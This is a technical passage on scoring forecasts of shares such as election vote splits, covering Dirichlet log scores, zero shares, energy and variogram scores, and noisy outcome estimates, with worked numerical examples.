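Reversed relative entropy gives a smaller penalty than ordinary relative entropy to forecasts that are too low, and a larger penalty to forecasts that are too high. For a party that gets 2%, a forecast of 0.5% adds 0.0081 under the reversed version and 0.0127 under the ordinary one, while a forecast of 3.5% adds 0.0046 and 0.0038 respectively.

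Forecast A is (40, 39, 19, 2)%, forecast B is (45, 35, 19.5, 0.5)%, and the outcome is (45, 35, 18, 2)%. At a concentration of κ = 200, the Dirichlet parameters κpᵢ are whole numbers (80, 78, 38 and 4 for A, and 90, 70, 39 and 1 for B), so both forecasts can be scored exactly.

| | κ × reversed relative entropy | −½ Σ log pᵢ | Terms common to both | Approximate log score | Exact log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
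| A | 1.07 | 3.72 | −12.67 | −7.88 | −7.85 |
| B | 1.74 | 4.39 | −12.67 | −6.54 | −6.45 |

A is ahead by 1.40, so it gave the actual result about four times the density that B did. Reversed relative entropy accounts for about half of the gap. The other half comes mostly from −½ Σ log pᵢ, which penalizes B for its tiny forecast for Party 4. That term doesn't grow with the concentration κ, so it matters less when κ is large. At κ = 2,000 it contributes 0.7 to a gap of 7.3.

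The evaluator's choice of concentration can therefore decide the ranking. If B had forecast 1% for Party 4 and 19% for Party 3, A would be ahead at a concentration of 100, −7.33 to −7.15, but the revised B would be ahead at 200, −7.90 to −7.85. As with relative entropy, merging Parties 3 and 4 puts the original B ahead, by 1.05 at a concentration of 200. The merged forecasts are still Dirichlet, with the same concentration.

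### Which report the shared concentration rewards

The log score is strictly proper, so a forecaster whose belief is a Dirichlet with the evaluator's fixed concentration κ does best by reporting its mean. For other beliefs, the best report is the composition p for which ψ(κpᵢ) − E[log Yᵢ] is the same for every part, where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. For large x, ψ(x) is close to log x, and if it equalled log x, the best report would be exactly the log-ratio centre. Because ψ(x) is actually roughly log(x − ½), the best report for a small party is slightly above the centre.

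The party that is equally likely to get 1% or 9% has a mean share of 5% and a log-ratio centre of 3.1%. If the evaluator sets the concentration at 200, the best report is 3.3%. It falls below the mean because that concentration implies a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the forecaster expects the share to be 4 points from its mean. If forecasters could also choose the concentration, the best report would be a mean of 5.0% with a concentration of about 22.

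The distortion can be larger. *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Inbound Tourism Demand* (2026) gives the average logarithm of a Dirichlet share as ψ(κmᵢ) − ψ(κ), where mᵢ is the share's mean and κ is the concentration. This is lower than log mᵢ. Suppose a forecaster's belief about a small party's share has a mean of 2% and a concentration of 20, as in a by-election, with all other parties combined into one category. If the evaluator scores with a concentration of 252, the forecaster's best report is 0.6%. An evaluator who wants forecasters to report their means should use squared error or ordinary relative entropy, or let forecasters state their own concentrations.

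The same logarithms affect models fitted by maximizing a Dirichlet likelihood. In *The continuous categorical*, Gordon-Rodriguez, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2020) simulated a million small samples for each of many settings and averaged the fitted means. The Dirichlet estimates were biased, by up to several percentage points when the data did not come from a Dirichlet distribution.

### Zeros

A party that wins no votes usually makes the Dirichlet score infinite, and the sign depends on the forecast. The density contains yᵢ raised to the power κpᵢ − 1. As the share yᵢ approaches zero, the density falls to zero if κpᵢ is above 1, which makes the forecast infinitely bad, and rises without limit if κpᵢ is below 1, which makes it infinitely good. At a concentration of κ = 200, κpᵢ equals 1 when the forecast is 0.5%. If Party 4 had withdrawn, A's 2% would have earned an infinite penalty, and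 a forecast of 0.4% would have won regardless of its errors on the other parties. B, at exactly 0.5%, would have received a finite score.

A forecast can't be zero, because every parameter must be positive. The penalty for moving a forecast towards zero is smaller than under the Aitchison distance. Once κpᵢ is well below 1, each tenfold cut in the forecast adds about 2.3 to the score if the party gets votes.

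Evaluators can replace zeros with small numbers, which causes the problems described for log-ratios, or use a distribution that allows zeros. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues propose the *continuous categorical*, whose density is proportional to ∏ λᵢ^yᵢ, where the yᵢ are the shares and the λᵢ are parameters. Its logarithm is linear in the shares, so it stays finite when a share is zero, and the best-fitting distribution has the same mean as the data. They tested it on the 650 constituencies of the 2019 British general election, predicting vote shares from region, type of area, size of electorate and previous turnout. With a linear model, the average error on held-out seats was 7.5 points for the continuous categorical and 10.5 for the Dirichlet. With a small neural network, the errors were 7.2 and 8.7 points.

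That is good evidence for using it to fit averages. It would be an odd forecast distribution, though, because its density can peak only at the corners of the simplex (or be flat). A forecaster expecting something like (40, 39, 19, 2)% would have to treat one party winning 100% as the most likely result. The distribution also has no concentration parameter, so it can't distinguish confident forecasters from cautious ones.

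Other distributions give exact zeros a positive probability while keeping a peak in the interior. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) uses a mixed Dirichlet, which it tests on the same British data without altering the zeros. *Rectified Fisher-Bingham Model for Compositional Data with Zeros* (2026) proposes another and measures its fit with the log score, which can also be used to evaluate forecasts. For elections, it would be simpler to score predictions of which parties stand separately, as suggested for log-ratios, and use a Dirichlet only for the shares of the parties that do.

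### Overconfidence and plug-in scores

When forecasters choose their own concentrations, one overconfident forecast can outweigh many good ones. If the person behind A had stated a concentration of 5,000, which implies a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a 35% party, the score would have been 13.0 instead of −7.9. A forecaster who had gained 2 points on a rival in each of ten other elections would lose that lead in this one.

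The approximation shows why overstating the concentration is penalized more than understating it. If R is the reversed relative entropy, the part of the score that depends on κ is about κR − ((K − 1)/2) log κ. The penalty for too high a concentration grows in proportion to κ, while the penalty for too low a concentration grows only in proportion to its logarithm. In hindsight, the best concentration for A was (K − 1)/(2R), or about 280. Stating one ten times lower would have worsened the score by a little over 2 points, and stating one ten times higher would have worsened it by 10. Bell-curve forecasts have the same asymmetry. *Modeling local predictive ability using power-transformed Gaussian processes* (2024) shows that the random part of their log score scales with the true variance divided by the stated variance, so halving the stated standard deviation makes the scores vary four times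 as widely.

Heavy penalties for false certainty help the log score detect skill over a long series. With five or six elections, though, the ranking can depend on which forecaster happened to be confident in the wrong year. The reward for accuracy also has no limit, because a forecast that is exactly right keeps scoring better as its concentration rises. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in fitting, where a flexible model can improve its likelihood indefinitely by concentrating its density on a single observation.

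An evaluator can cap the certainty of all forecasts in advance. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), on deaths in armed conflict, did this by adding one sample in every outcome range to each forecast before computing the log score. No range then has zero probability, and the fixed number of samples limits how certain any forecast can be. For shares, a published maximum concentration would have the same effect.

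Researchers who build Dirichlet models often report a *plug-in* log score, which puts single best estimates of the mean composition and the concentration into the density and ignores uncertainty about them. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) uses such a score for forecasts of how far ahead Airbnb guests booked during the pandemic, divided into ten monthly parts. One model treated the pandemic as a sudden step and another as a gradual shift. Over 28 one-month-ahead forecasts, their Aitchison distances were almost the same, 0.932 and 0.921. The average log density, for which higher is better, was 21.0 for the sudden step and 26.4 for the gradual shift. The sudden-step model's 80% ranges contained 66% of the actual shares, while the gradual-shift model's contained 80%, so the log score seems to have penalized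 overconfidence that Aitchison distance does not measure.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. Katz points out that the plug-in score ignores uncertainty in the parameters. The alternative is to compute the density for many plausible parameter values, average the densities and take the logarithm of the average, as *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (2026) does for forecasts of disease counts.

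Suppose a four-party model gives equal chances to concentrations of 100 and 1,000. The plug-in version uses their average, 550. For an error as large as A's, the plug-in score is better than the full one by 0.6. For an error with a reversed relative entropy of 0.02, about four times A's, it is worse by almost 6, because the full version still allows for a concentration of 100. Plug-in scoring therefore replaces the model's forecast with a narrower one, and when the outcome is a surprise, this lowers the scores of models with the most uncertain parameters most.

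### A Dirichlet model of British by-elections

Hanretty's by-election model is a full example of Dirichlet forecasting, and it has to allow for parties that do not stand. A by-election fills a single vacant seat, so local polls are rare. The model covers all 468 contests from 1945 to 2019 and splits the vote in each into five shares: Conservative, Labour, Liberal, Scottish and Welsh nationalists combined, and all others. The mean shares depend on 31 predictors, including the previous result in the seat, changes in national polls and which parties have a candidate. All contests share one concentration parameter, estimated at 20, with a 95% range from 18.4 to 21.5.

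| | Model, each contest left out in turn | National polls applied to the seat | Local polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 4.0 points | 5.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Median absolute error | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Winners correct | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Results inside the 95% range | 95% | 52% | 59% |

The local-poll column covers a different and more newsworthy set, 111 polls in 71 contests, and counts only the parties each poll reported. The model's average covers all five parts, including many parties that everybody knew were absent, so comparing 4.0 with 3.6 probably makes the model look better than it is. The poll ranges also allow only for sampling error, so 59% is less surprising. Still, the model costs almost nothing to run and beats the obvious baseline, the previous result adjusted by the swing in national polls.

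Coverage is good overall, but the model may fit the large parties poorly. On the contests used to fit it, errors averaged 3.6 points across the five parts. They averaged 1.9 for the nationalists and 3.0 for the others, so about 4.5 for the three main parties. But a concentration of 20 implies an average miss of nearly 9 points for a party expected to get 45%. The same concentration has to describe both the big parties and the erratic small ones, and here it seems to have made the forecasts for the big parties too wide.

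The model includes indicators for whether each party has a candidate, which push the expected share of an absent party towards zero. Hanretty also replaces the zeros in the results with 1/40,000, less than one vote in an average by-election, and says the exact value doesn't matter because Dirichlet regression minimizes errors in shares, not in logarithms. That is doubtful, since the density depends on the outcome only through the logarithms of the shares. At a concentration of 20, the best-fitting mean for a party that never stands is about 0.7% with 1/40,000, 1.0% with 1/4,000 and 0.5% with 1/400,000. Hanretty is right that this barely changes errors in percentage points, but a log score would change by about 2 per absent party for each tenfold change in the inserted value, which is more than the gap between A and B.

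The zeros also complicate Hanretty's comparison of the Dirichlet model with the usual method in political science, a regression on log-ratios. The regression's average error on the data used to fit it was nearly twice the Dirichlet model's. But when a party on 35% withdraws, the value inserted in place of its zero share moves its log-ratio to an equal rival by 9.5, while an ordinary swing of a few points moves it by perhaps 0.2. A regression that minimizes squared errors in log-ratios will therefore mainly fit which parties are standing. The comparison would be fairer on contests where the same parties stood, or with a separate model of candidacy for both methods.

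## Energy scores and part-by-part scores for full distributions

Computing a Dirichlet score requires a formula for the forecaster's density, which few people could write down. People find it easier to list possible results, such as 40%, 45% or 50% for a party. A language model can also produce such a list, and Bauer and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 German elections produced one. A list has no density between its entries, so, as scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* points out, an evaluator can't compute a log score without assuming a shape for the distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and its extension to several shares, the *energy score*, need no such assumption.

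### Scenarios for one share

The CRPS, the limit of the RPS for ever narrower ranges, also has a formula that uses only distances:

CRPS = E abs(X − y) − ½ E abs(X − X′)

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two scenarios drawn independently at random from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between a scenario and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two scenarios. Without the second term, forecasters would do best to put every scenario at their median.

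Suppose the scenarios are 40%, 45% and 50%, and the outcome is 42%. The misses are 2, 3 and 8 points, or 4.33 on average. Two scenarios picked at random, with repeats allowed, are 4.44 points apart on average. The CRPS is the average miss minus half that distance, 4.33 − 2.22, or 2.1 points. A single forecast of 45% would have scored 3. If the outcome had been exactly 45%, the single forecast would have scored 0 and the three scenarios 1.1.

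Forecasters can also attach probabilities to their scenarios, as in *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025). The evaluator then uses these probabilities as weights in both averages. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same three scenarios would score 1.45 for an outcome of 42%. *From Samples to Scenarios* also reports the distance from the outcome to the closest scenario, but this is a poor basis for ranking forecasters because it ignores the stated probabilities and never gets worse when a forecaster adds scenarios.

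An evaluator can also ask a language model the same question 100 times and treat the answers as scenarios. But each answer is probably a best guess, so the spread of the answers may be much smaller than the uncertainty about the result. It is safer to ask the model for scenarios that cover the range of possible results.

### The penalty for a short list

A short list of random scenarios scores worse on average than the distribution it came from. According to scoringrules, the expected extra penalty for M random scenarios is the average distance between two of them, divided by 2M. If the forecaster's distribution is exactly right, this penalty is 1/M of the distribution's own expected score, or 20% for 5 scenarios, 10% for 10 and 1% for 100. Five scenarios from the right distribution therefore score worse on average than thousands from a bell curve twice as wide as it should be, for which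 the penalty is 16%.

The *fair* version of the score removes this bias by leaving out pairs in which the same scenario is picked twice. In the example, this raises the average distance between scenarios from 4.44 to 6.67 points and lowers the score from 2.1 to 1.0. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts in the French Alps, uses the fair versions of both the CRPS and the energy score.

The correction assumes that the scenarios are random draws. If forecasters choose them, the fair score is easy to exploit. Someone who submits two scenarios, 0% and 100%, gets a perfect fair score of zero whatever happens. With three scenarios, replacing 40% and 50% with 0% and 100% leaves the fair score at 1.0, while the ordinary CRPS rises from 2.1 to 12.1. An evaluator should therefore use the fair version for simulations and the ordinary one for lists written by a person or a language model. Under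 the ordinary CRPS, the best three scenarios to submit are the forecaster's 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles. If the true distribution is a bell curve, the expected score for that list is 6% worse than for the full distribution, compared with 33% worse for three random scenarios.

### Scenarios for a whole composition

For several shares, the simplest approach is to compute the CRPS for each part and add up the results. The energy score instead treats each scenario as one point and measures straight-line distances between compositions:

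ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Neither score depends on the order of the parts, and both accept shares of zero. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* and other work treat the energy score as the standard choice for forecasts of several numbers at once. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) applies it to the shares of virus variants, where the outcome itself is uncertain.

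If a forecaster submits a single composition, the second term of each score is zero. The summed CRPS is the sum of the absolute errors, 10 points for forecast A and 3 for forecast B. The energy score is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, 6.5 points for A and 2.1 for B.

A single-composition forecast expresses complete certainty, but its energy score is only as large as its error. Under the Dirichlet log score, the penalty for A grows without limit as the stated concentration rises. One overconfident forecast therefore can't ruin a long record under the energy score, but the score also does less to expose overconfidence.

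Some evaluators raise the distances in the energy score to a power between 0 and 2. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that at a power of 2 the score becomes the squared error of the mean, so it no longer depends on the stated uncertainty. Powers below 1 can help when extreme outcomes make averages unreliable, but shares always lie between 0% and 100%, so there is little reason to use a power other than 1.

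### How the parts move together

The summed CRPS uses each part's distribution separately, so it can't reward a forecaster for knowing which parties gain at each other's expense. With three parts this costs little, because the variances already determine the covariances. Since the shares sum to 100%, the third party's variance is the variance of the other two combined, which gives

Cov(1, 2) = ½ (Var(3) − Var(1) − Var(2))

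If the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 2 points, the covariance of the first two parties must be −7, a correlation of −0.78. (Two forecasts with the same covariances can still differ in subtler ways.)

With K parts there are K(K − 1)/2 covariances. Because the shares sum to 100%, each part's covariances with the others must add up to minus its own variance, which imposes K conditions. That leaves K(K − 3)/2 covariances free, which is none for three parts, two for four, and 20 for the eight lines of New Zealand's result.

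Suppose four parties are each expected to get 25%, and each will end up four points higher or lower. In forecast one, Parties 1 and 2 trade votes with each other, and so do Parties 3 and 4. In forecast two, Party 1 trades with Party 3 and Party 2 with Party 4. Each forecast has four equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | Forecast one | Forecast two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (29, 21, 29, 21)% | (29, 29, 21, 21)% |
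| 2 | (29, 21, 21, 29)% | (29, 21, 21, 29)% |
| 3 | (21, 29, 29, 21)% | (21, 29, 29, 21)% |
| 4 | (21, 29, 21, 29)% | (21, 21, 29, 29)% |

The outcome is (29, 21, 29, 21)%, which is a scenario in forecast one but not in forecast two. Both forecasts give every party an even chance of 21% or 29%, so each party's CRPS is 2 points and the summed CRPS is 8 points for both. For forecast one, the distances from the scenarios to the outcome are 0, 11.3, 11.3 and 16 points, an average of 9.7. For forecast two, all four distances are 11.3. Subtracting half the average distance between two picks, which is 4.8 for both forecasts, gives energy scores of 4.8 for forecast one and 6.5 for forecast two.

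Waghmare and Ziegel say that the energy score stays strictly proper for a family of other distances, including the sum of absolute differences. But with that distance, the energy score is the summed CRPS, which is proper but not strictly proper, because in this example it gives two different forecasts the same score whatever the outcome.

The energy score can distinguish the two forecasts because it also covers combinations of shares, such as the total for a possible coalition, while the summed CRPS covers only the individual shares. The length of a list of numbers is proportional to the average size of its weighted sums, taken over every direction, so the energy score is proportional to the average CRPS over all weighted sums of the shares.

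### How strongly the energy score responds to wrong correlations

Averaging over all those sums makes the score less sensitive to wrong correlations. A wrong correlation makes the forecast too wide for some sums and too narrow for others, and the CRPS penalizes a wrong width only lightly. If the true distribution is a bell curve, a forecast with the right centre but only three quarters of the right standard deviation has an expected CRPS just 2% worse than that of the true distribution.

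Pinson and Tastu found in 2013 that the energy score responds mainly to errors in the mean and much less to errors in the variance or the correlation, which made many forecasters wary of it. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) repeated and extended the experiment with two variables that follow bell curves. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the forecast scored only about 5% worse than the true distribution on the energy score, but about 25% worse on the variogram score, described below. It scored about 175% worse on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means and covariances and suits bell curves especially well.

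Ziel and Berk argue that these percentages are the wrong measure, because a small gap between two forecasters' scores can still be reliable if luck barely affects it. They instead divided the average gap by the uncertainty in that average. This is the Diebold–Mariano statistic, and values above about 2 are hard to explain by luck. With a true correlation of zero and 512 forecasts, the statistic for the energy score reached 4 when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score. By this measure, the energy score was nearly as good as a score tailored to the problem.

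The four-party example supports their argument. If forecast one is right, forecast two's expected energy score is 17% worse and its expected variogram score is 100% worse. But under both scores, forecast one wins when scenario 1 or 4 occurs and ties when scenario 2 or 3 occurs, so the variogram score's larger gap doesn't help identify the better forecaster any sooner.

But 512 forecasts is a lot. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a value of 4 after 512 forecasts corresponds to about 0.8 after 20 elections. The forecaster with the wrong correlation would then still be ahead about one time in five. Pic and colleagues also cite evidence that the energy score discriminates less well as variables are added, and both experiments used only two variables. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes another criticism,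 that the energy score can't tell a good representation of a distribution from a very sparse one.

An evaluator can check how much the correlations contribute to a score by shuffling each variable's values separately across the scenarios and comparing the scores before and after, as *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) does. The shuffle keeps each variable's own distribution but removes its links with the others. In the four-party example, a full shuffle gives an energy score of 5.4. Forecast one scores better, at 4.8, and forecast two scores worse, at 6.5, so the second forecaster would have done better by treating the parties' shares as independent. The test needs care with shares, because the shuffled scenarios no longer sum to 100%. One of them has all four parties at 29%, a total of 116%.

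### Variogram scores and scores for coalitions

The *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, compares the gaps between pairs of parts:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (E abs(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)^p − abs(yᵢ − yⱼ)^p)²

The sum runs over pairs of parts, wᵢⱼ is the weight on each pair, and the power p is usually 0.5 or 1. In the four-party example, with p = 1, equal weights and each pair counted once, forecast one scores 64 and forecast two scores 192. Forecast one correctly put Parties 1 and 2 eight points apart, while forecast two put Parties 1 and 3 eight points apart when in fact they tied.

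The variogram score is usually criticized because it can't detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount for every variable. Ziel and Berk found that it failed to pick up errors in the mean. A forecast of shares can't be too high for every party at once, because the shares must sum to 100%. But the score uses only the sizes of the gaps between parties, not who is ahead. If the outcome is (45, 35, 18, 2)%, a forecast of (5, 15, 32, 48)% has the same gaps and gets a perfect score of zero. An evaluator should therefore use the variogram score only alongside another score.

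Another approach is to score the quantities people care about. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score stays proper if an evaluator applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome. A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the transformation is one-to-one, so that it loses no information.

For an election, an obvious transformation is to add up the shares of possible coalition partners. In the example, forecast one gave Parties 1 and 3 a combined share of 42%, 50% or 58%, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Forecast two put all its probability on 50%. The parties got 58%, so the CRPS for their combined share is 5 points for forecast one and 8 for forecast two. Adding the CRPS for Party 1's other two possible pairings brings the totals to 6 and 10 points. These scores are in percentage points of the vote, so they are easier to interpret than a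 variogram score, and an evaluator can choose plausible coalitions.

Ziel and Berk propose a score that multiplies a part-by-part score by a score for the dependence between variables. It was more sensitive than the energy score in percentage terms (12% against 5% in the case above), but less reliable on the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Estimating it also takes a long series of outcomes, which elections don't provide.

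The Dawid–Sebastiani score requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible when the shares sum to 100%. Dropping one part solves this, and the score is the same whichever part the evaluator drops. But the matrix still can't be inverted in the four-party example, where one party's share determines another's exactly.

Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores, because no single score detects every kind of error well. Using several helps a forecaster find out what went wrong, but a contest organizer should still name one main score in advance.

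### Percentage points or log-ratios

An evaluator can also compute the energy score with the Aitchison distance instead of the straight-line distance between shares. The change to log-ratio coordinates is one-to-one when all shares are positive, so by Pic and colleagues' result the score is strictly proper with either distance. A forecaster who supplies a full distribution should therefore report the same honest distribution in both cases, whereas for point forecasts the choice of distance changes the best report from the mean to the log-ratio centre.

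The versions differ in how heavily they penalize errors on small parts. If the shares start at (45, 35, 18, 2)%, moving one point to Party 1 from either Party 4 or Party 2 covers a straight-line distance of 1.4 points. The Aitchison distance is 0.61 if the point comes from Party 4 and 0.036 if it comes from Party 2, so the move from Party 4 counts 17 times as much. When each forecast is a single composition, the log-ratio energy score equals the Aitchison distance, so it ranks A above B, while the version in percentage points ranks B above A.

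Zeros cause more trouble here than for point forecasts. If a forecaster submits 1,000 scenarios in whole percentages and a small party has 0% in one of them, both averages in the formula become infinite, so the score is undefined. Asking for more decimals or announcing a minimum share avoids this.

### The American energy mix

Katz has used both kinds of score to evaluate forecasts of real compositions. For the renewable-energy mix, Katz and Maierhofer drew 2,000 scenarios for each forecast. Their CRPS formula sums absolute differences over the seven sources, so it is the summed CRPS. Lower scores are better in both halves of the table.

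| | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRPS, in percentage points* | | | |
| Dirichlet model | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Log-ratio model | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Same month last year | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| *Aitchison error of the mean forecast* | | | |
| Dirichlet model | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.162 |
| Log-ratio model | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Same month last year | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.148 |

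(The CRPS values are so low that they are probably averages over the seven sources and not sums. This doesn't affect the ranking.)

The Dirichlet model has the best CRPS at every horizon, 27% better than the log-ratio model at one month and 21% better at twelve. But the last column shows that copying last year's mix gave a lower Aitchison error than the Dirichlet model a year ahead, 0.148 against 0.162. The baseline's CRPS was worse, 1.20 against 0.84, partly because Katz and Maierhofer gave it no uncertainty. They repeated the same composition 2,000 times, so its CRPS is its absolute error. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a single-value forecast at the right centre has an expected CRPS 1.41 times that of a forecast with the right centre and spread. The baseline's CRPS a year ahead is 1.43 times the Dirichlet model's, so the missing spread could explain the model's entire advantage at that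 horizon. At one month the ratio is 2.5, and the model is clearly better. A fairer baseline would create scenarios by adding the copying method's errors from earlier years to last year's mix.

The summed CRPS also doesn't measure a possible strength of the log-ratio model, which estimates how the sources' shares vary together. With seven sources, 14 covariances are free. In a Dirichlet, every source's random deviations are negatively correlated with every other's. Relative to biofuels, the shares of solar and wind had a correlation of 0.97 over the 15 years, and those of hydro and wind about −0.86. Much of the 0.97 probably reflects the long growth of both wind and solar, so forecast errors may be less closely correlated. An energy score would have given the log-ratio model some credit for any correlations it got right.

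The Dirichlet model was less well calibrated than you might expect from the CRPS ranking. Its 90% ranges were too narrow one month ahead, where they contained 86% of the actual shares, and too wide twelve months ahead, where they contained 99%.

### Bookings during the pandemic

Katz also computed an energy score, using Aitchison distances, for forecasts of lead times, or how far ahead Airbnb guests booked. A second dataset divides bookings into seven parts by length of stay, and Katz compared the sudden-step and gradual-shift models on both datasets. Each score is an average over one-month-ahead forecasts, 28 for lead times and 21 for stays.

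| | Lead times: step | Lead times: gradual | Stays: step | Stays: gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score (lower is better) | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.186 | 0.187 |
| Aitchison distance (lower is better) | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| Plug-in log density (higher is better) | 21.0 | 26.4 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Actual shares inside 80% ranges | 66% | 80% | 83% | 86% |

A model with no allowance for the pandemic did much worse, with energy scores of 0.796 for lead times and 0.283 for stays. The energy score easily separated this model from the two that allowed for the pandemic. It couldn't separate those two from each other, even though the step model's ranges for lead times were clearly too narrow.

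Katz expected the tie on lead times because the two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate. The arithmetic of the CRPS supports this, because for a bell curve, 80% ranges that catch only 66% of outcomes imply a standard deviation about three quarters of the right size, which carries the 2% penalty calculated earlier. The 28 forecasts cover only seven months in four regions, all during the same pandemic, so a 2% difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. Anyone concerned about overconfidence should also report coverage or a log score.

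The two models tied on stays because larger regional differences cancelled out. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the gradual model's energy score was 20% better than the step model's (0.235 against 0.292). In Latin America it was 42% worse (0.188 against 0.132), because the jump in long stays there had largely reversed, while the gradual model assumes a permanent shift. Each region has only seven forecasts.

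Katz's use of log-ratios matters most for lengths of stay. Stays of up to seven nights made up 85% to 95% of bookings, and stays of 28 nights or more only about 1.5% before the pandemic. The Aitchison distance therefore gives the small categories of long stays far more weight than their share of bookings. That would suit a company studying the growth of long stays, but an energy score in percentage points would be more useful to one planning for total bookings.

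## Outcomes known only through samples and estimates: variants, markets and compute

An election ends in an official count, so the evaluator knows the outcome almost exactly. Most other shares are estimates. Laboratories read the genomes of a small sample of viruses, web analytics companies extrapolate from the traffic they can see, and outsiders infer an AI company's use of computing power from leaked accounts and electricity figures. An error in such an estimate affects every forecaster's score, and whether it also changes their ranking depends on the scoring rule.

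### Errors that add a constant

Squared error and relative entropy are both Bregman scores, with the form D(y, p) = φ(y) − φ(p) − ∇φ(p)·(y − p). Suppose the true composition is y, and the evaluator records an estimate ỹ that is right on average. The estimate and the forecast occur together only in the last term, which is linear in ỹ, so averaging over the errors puts y back in its place:

E[D(ỹ, p)] = D(y, p) + (E[φ(ỹ)] − φ(y))

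The bracket doesn't contain p, so the errors add the same amount to every forecaster's expected score and don't change the expected gaps between forecasters.

Suppose the outcome in the running example, (45, 35, 18, 2)%, gives the true market shares of four products, but the evaluator has only a random survey of 1,000 customers.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the true shares | 0.0042 | 0.0005 |
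| Average squared error against the survey | 0.0048 | 0.0011 |
| Relative entropy against the true shares | 0.0054 | 0.0133 |
| Average relative entropy against the survey | 0.0069 | 0.0148 |

A single survey can still rank A and B in the wrong order. B would score better than A on squared error in about 93% of such surveys, and A would score better than B on relative entropy in nearly 90%.

Patton (2011), *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, identifies the scores that rank forecasts correctly when the evaluator has only an imperfect measure of how much a price fluctuates. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proves that Bregman scores are the only ones that leave the expected gaps between forecasts' scores unchanged when an estimate replaces the true value, whether the forecasts are single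 numbers or lists of numbers. The result requires that the estimate's error be unpredictable from what people knew when they made the forecasts, which is slightly stricter than requiring the estimate to be right on average. An estimate that relied on one of the forecasts could fail this condition and favour that forecast.

Noise still makes it harder to tell forecasters apart. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, show that the variance of the gap between two forecasters' Bregman scores is proportional to the variance of the recorded outcome. They simulated 1,500 days of price changes and, over the last 1,000, compared a forecaster who used the right kind of model with three who used simpler ones. When they measured each day's volatility from a single daily price change, the Diebold–Mariano statistics were between 0.8 and 1.0, which could easily be due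 to chance. When they used price changes every five minutes, the same forecasts gave statistics between 3.5 and 4.0. Hoga and Dimitriadis found the same pattern in forecasts of American economic growth, where a measure that combined spending and income data separated forecasts made one quarter ahead from older ones more clearly than either kind of data did alone.

Two Bregman scores can still rank forecasts in opposite orders, as squared error and relative entropy do for A and B. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) warn of this in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*.

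### Scores that a noisy outcome distorts

Absolute error lacks this protection. Suppose a product has 2% of a market and the evaluator surveys 20 customers. Two times out of three, the survey will find no users of the product. The average total variation distance from the survey result is 2.7 points for a forecast of 2% and 2.0 points for a forecast of zero, so the correct forecast scores worse. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that, for medians, the problem goes away only if the estimate equals the true value. They advise extreme caution about published comparisons that used absolute error on forecasts of inflation or economic growth.

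Log-ratio scores fail for a different reason. The squared Aitchison distance is squared error on log-ratios, so errors in the outcome cancel if the log-ratios are right on average. They usually aren't when the estimated shares are right on average. Suppose the true share is 2% and the estimate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average logarithm corresponds to a share of about 1.7%, so a forecast of 1.6% scores better than the correct 2%, with an average squared distance of 0.160 against 0.167. The problem is worse with small samples, because a survey of 100 people has a 13% chance of missing a 2% product entirely, which makes the distance infinite. The Dirichlet log score has the same weakness.

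Aitchison distance can also be the better score. If the true share is 2% and the estimate is equally likely to be half or double that, the estimate averages 2.5%, so squared error favours a forecast of 2.4% over the correct one. The best forecast by Aitchison distance would be almost exactly 2%. An evaluator should therefore ask whether errors in the estimate are additive, as in a random sample, or multiplicative, as in many estimates of computing power.

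According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), noise in the recorded outcome also generally makes scores for full distributions favour wider forecasts. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts that a party's true share is 45% and correctly believes the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the evaluator checks the forecast against a survey of 1,000 people, the forecaster would score best on average by stating a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

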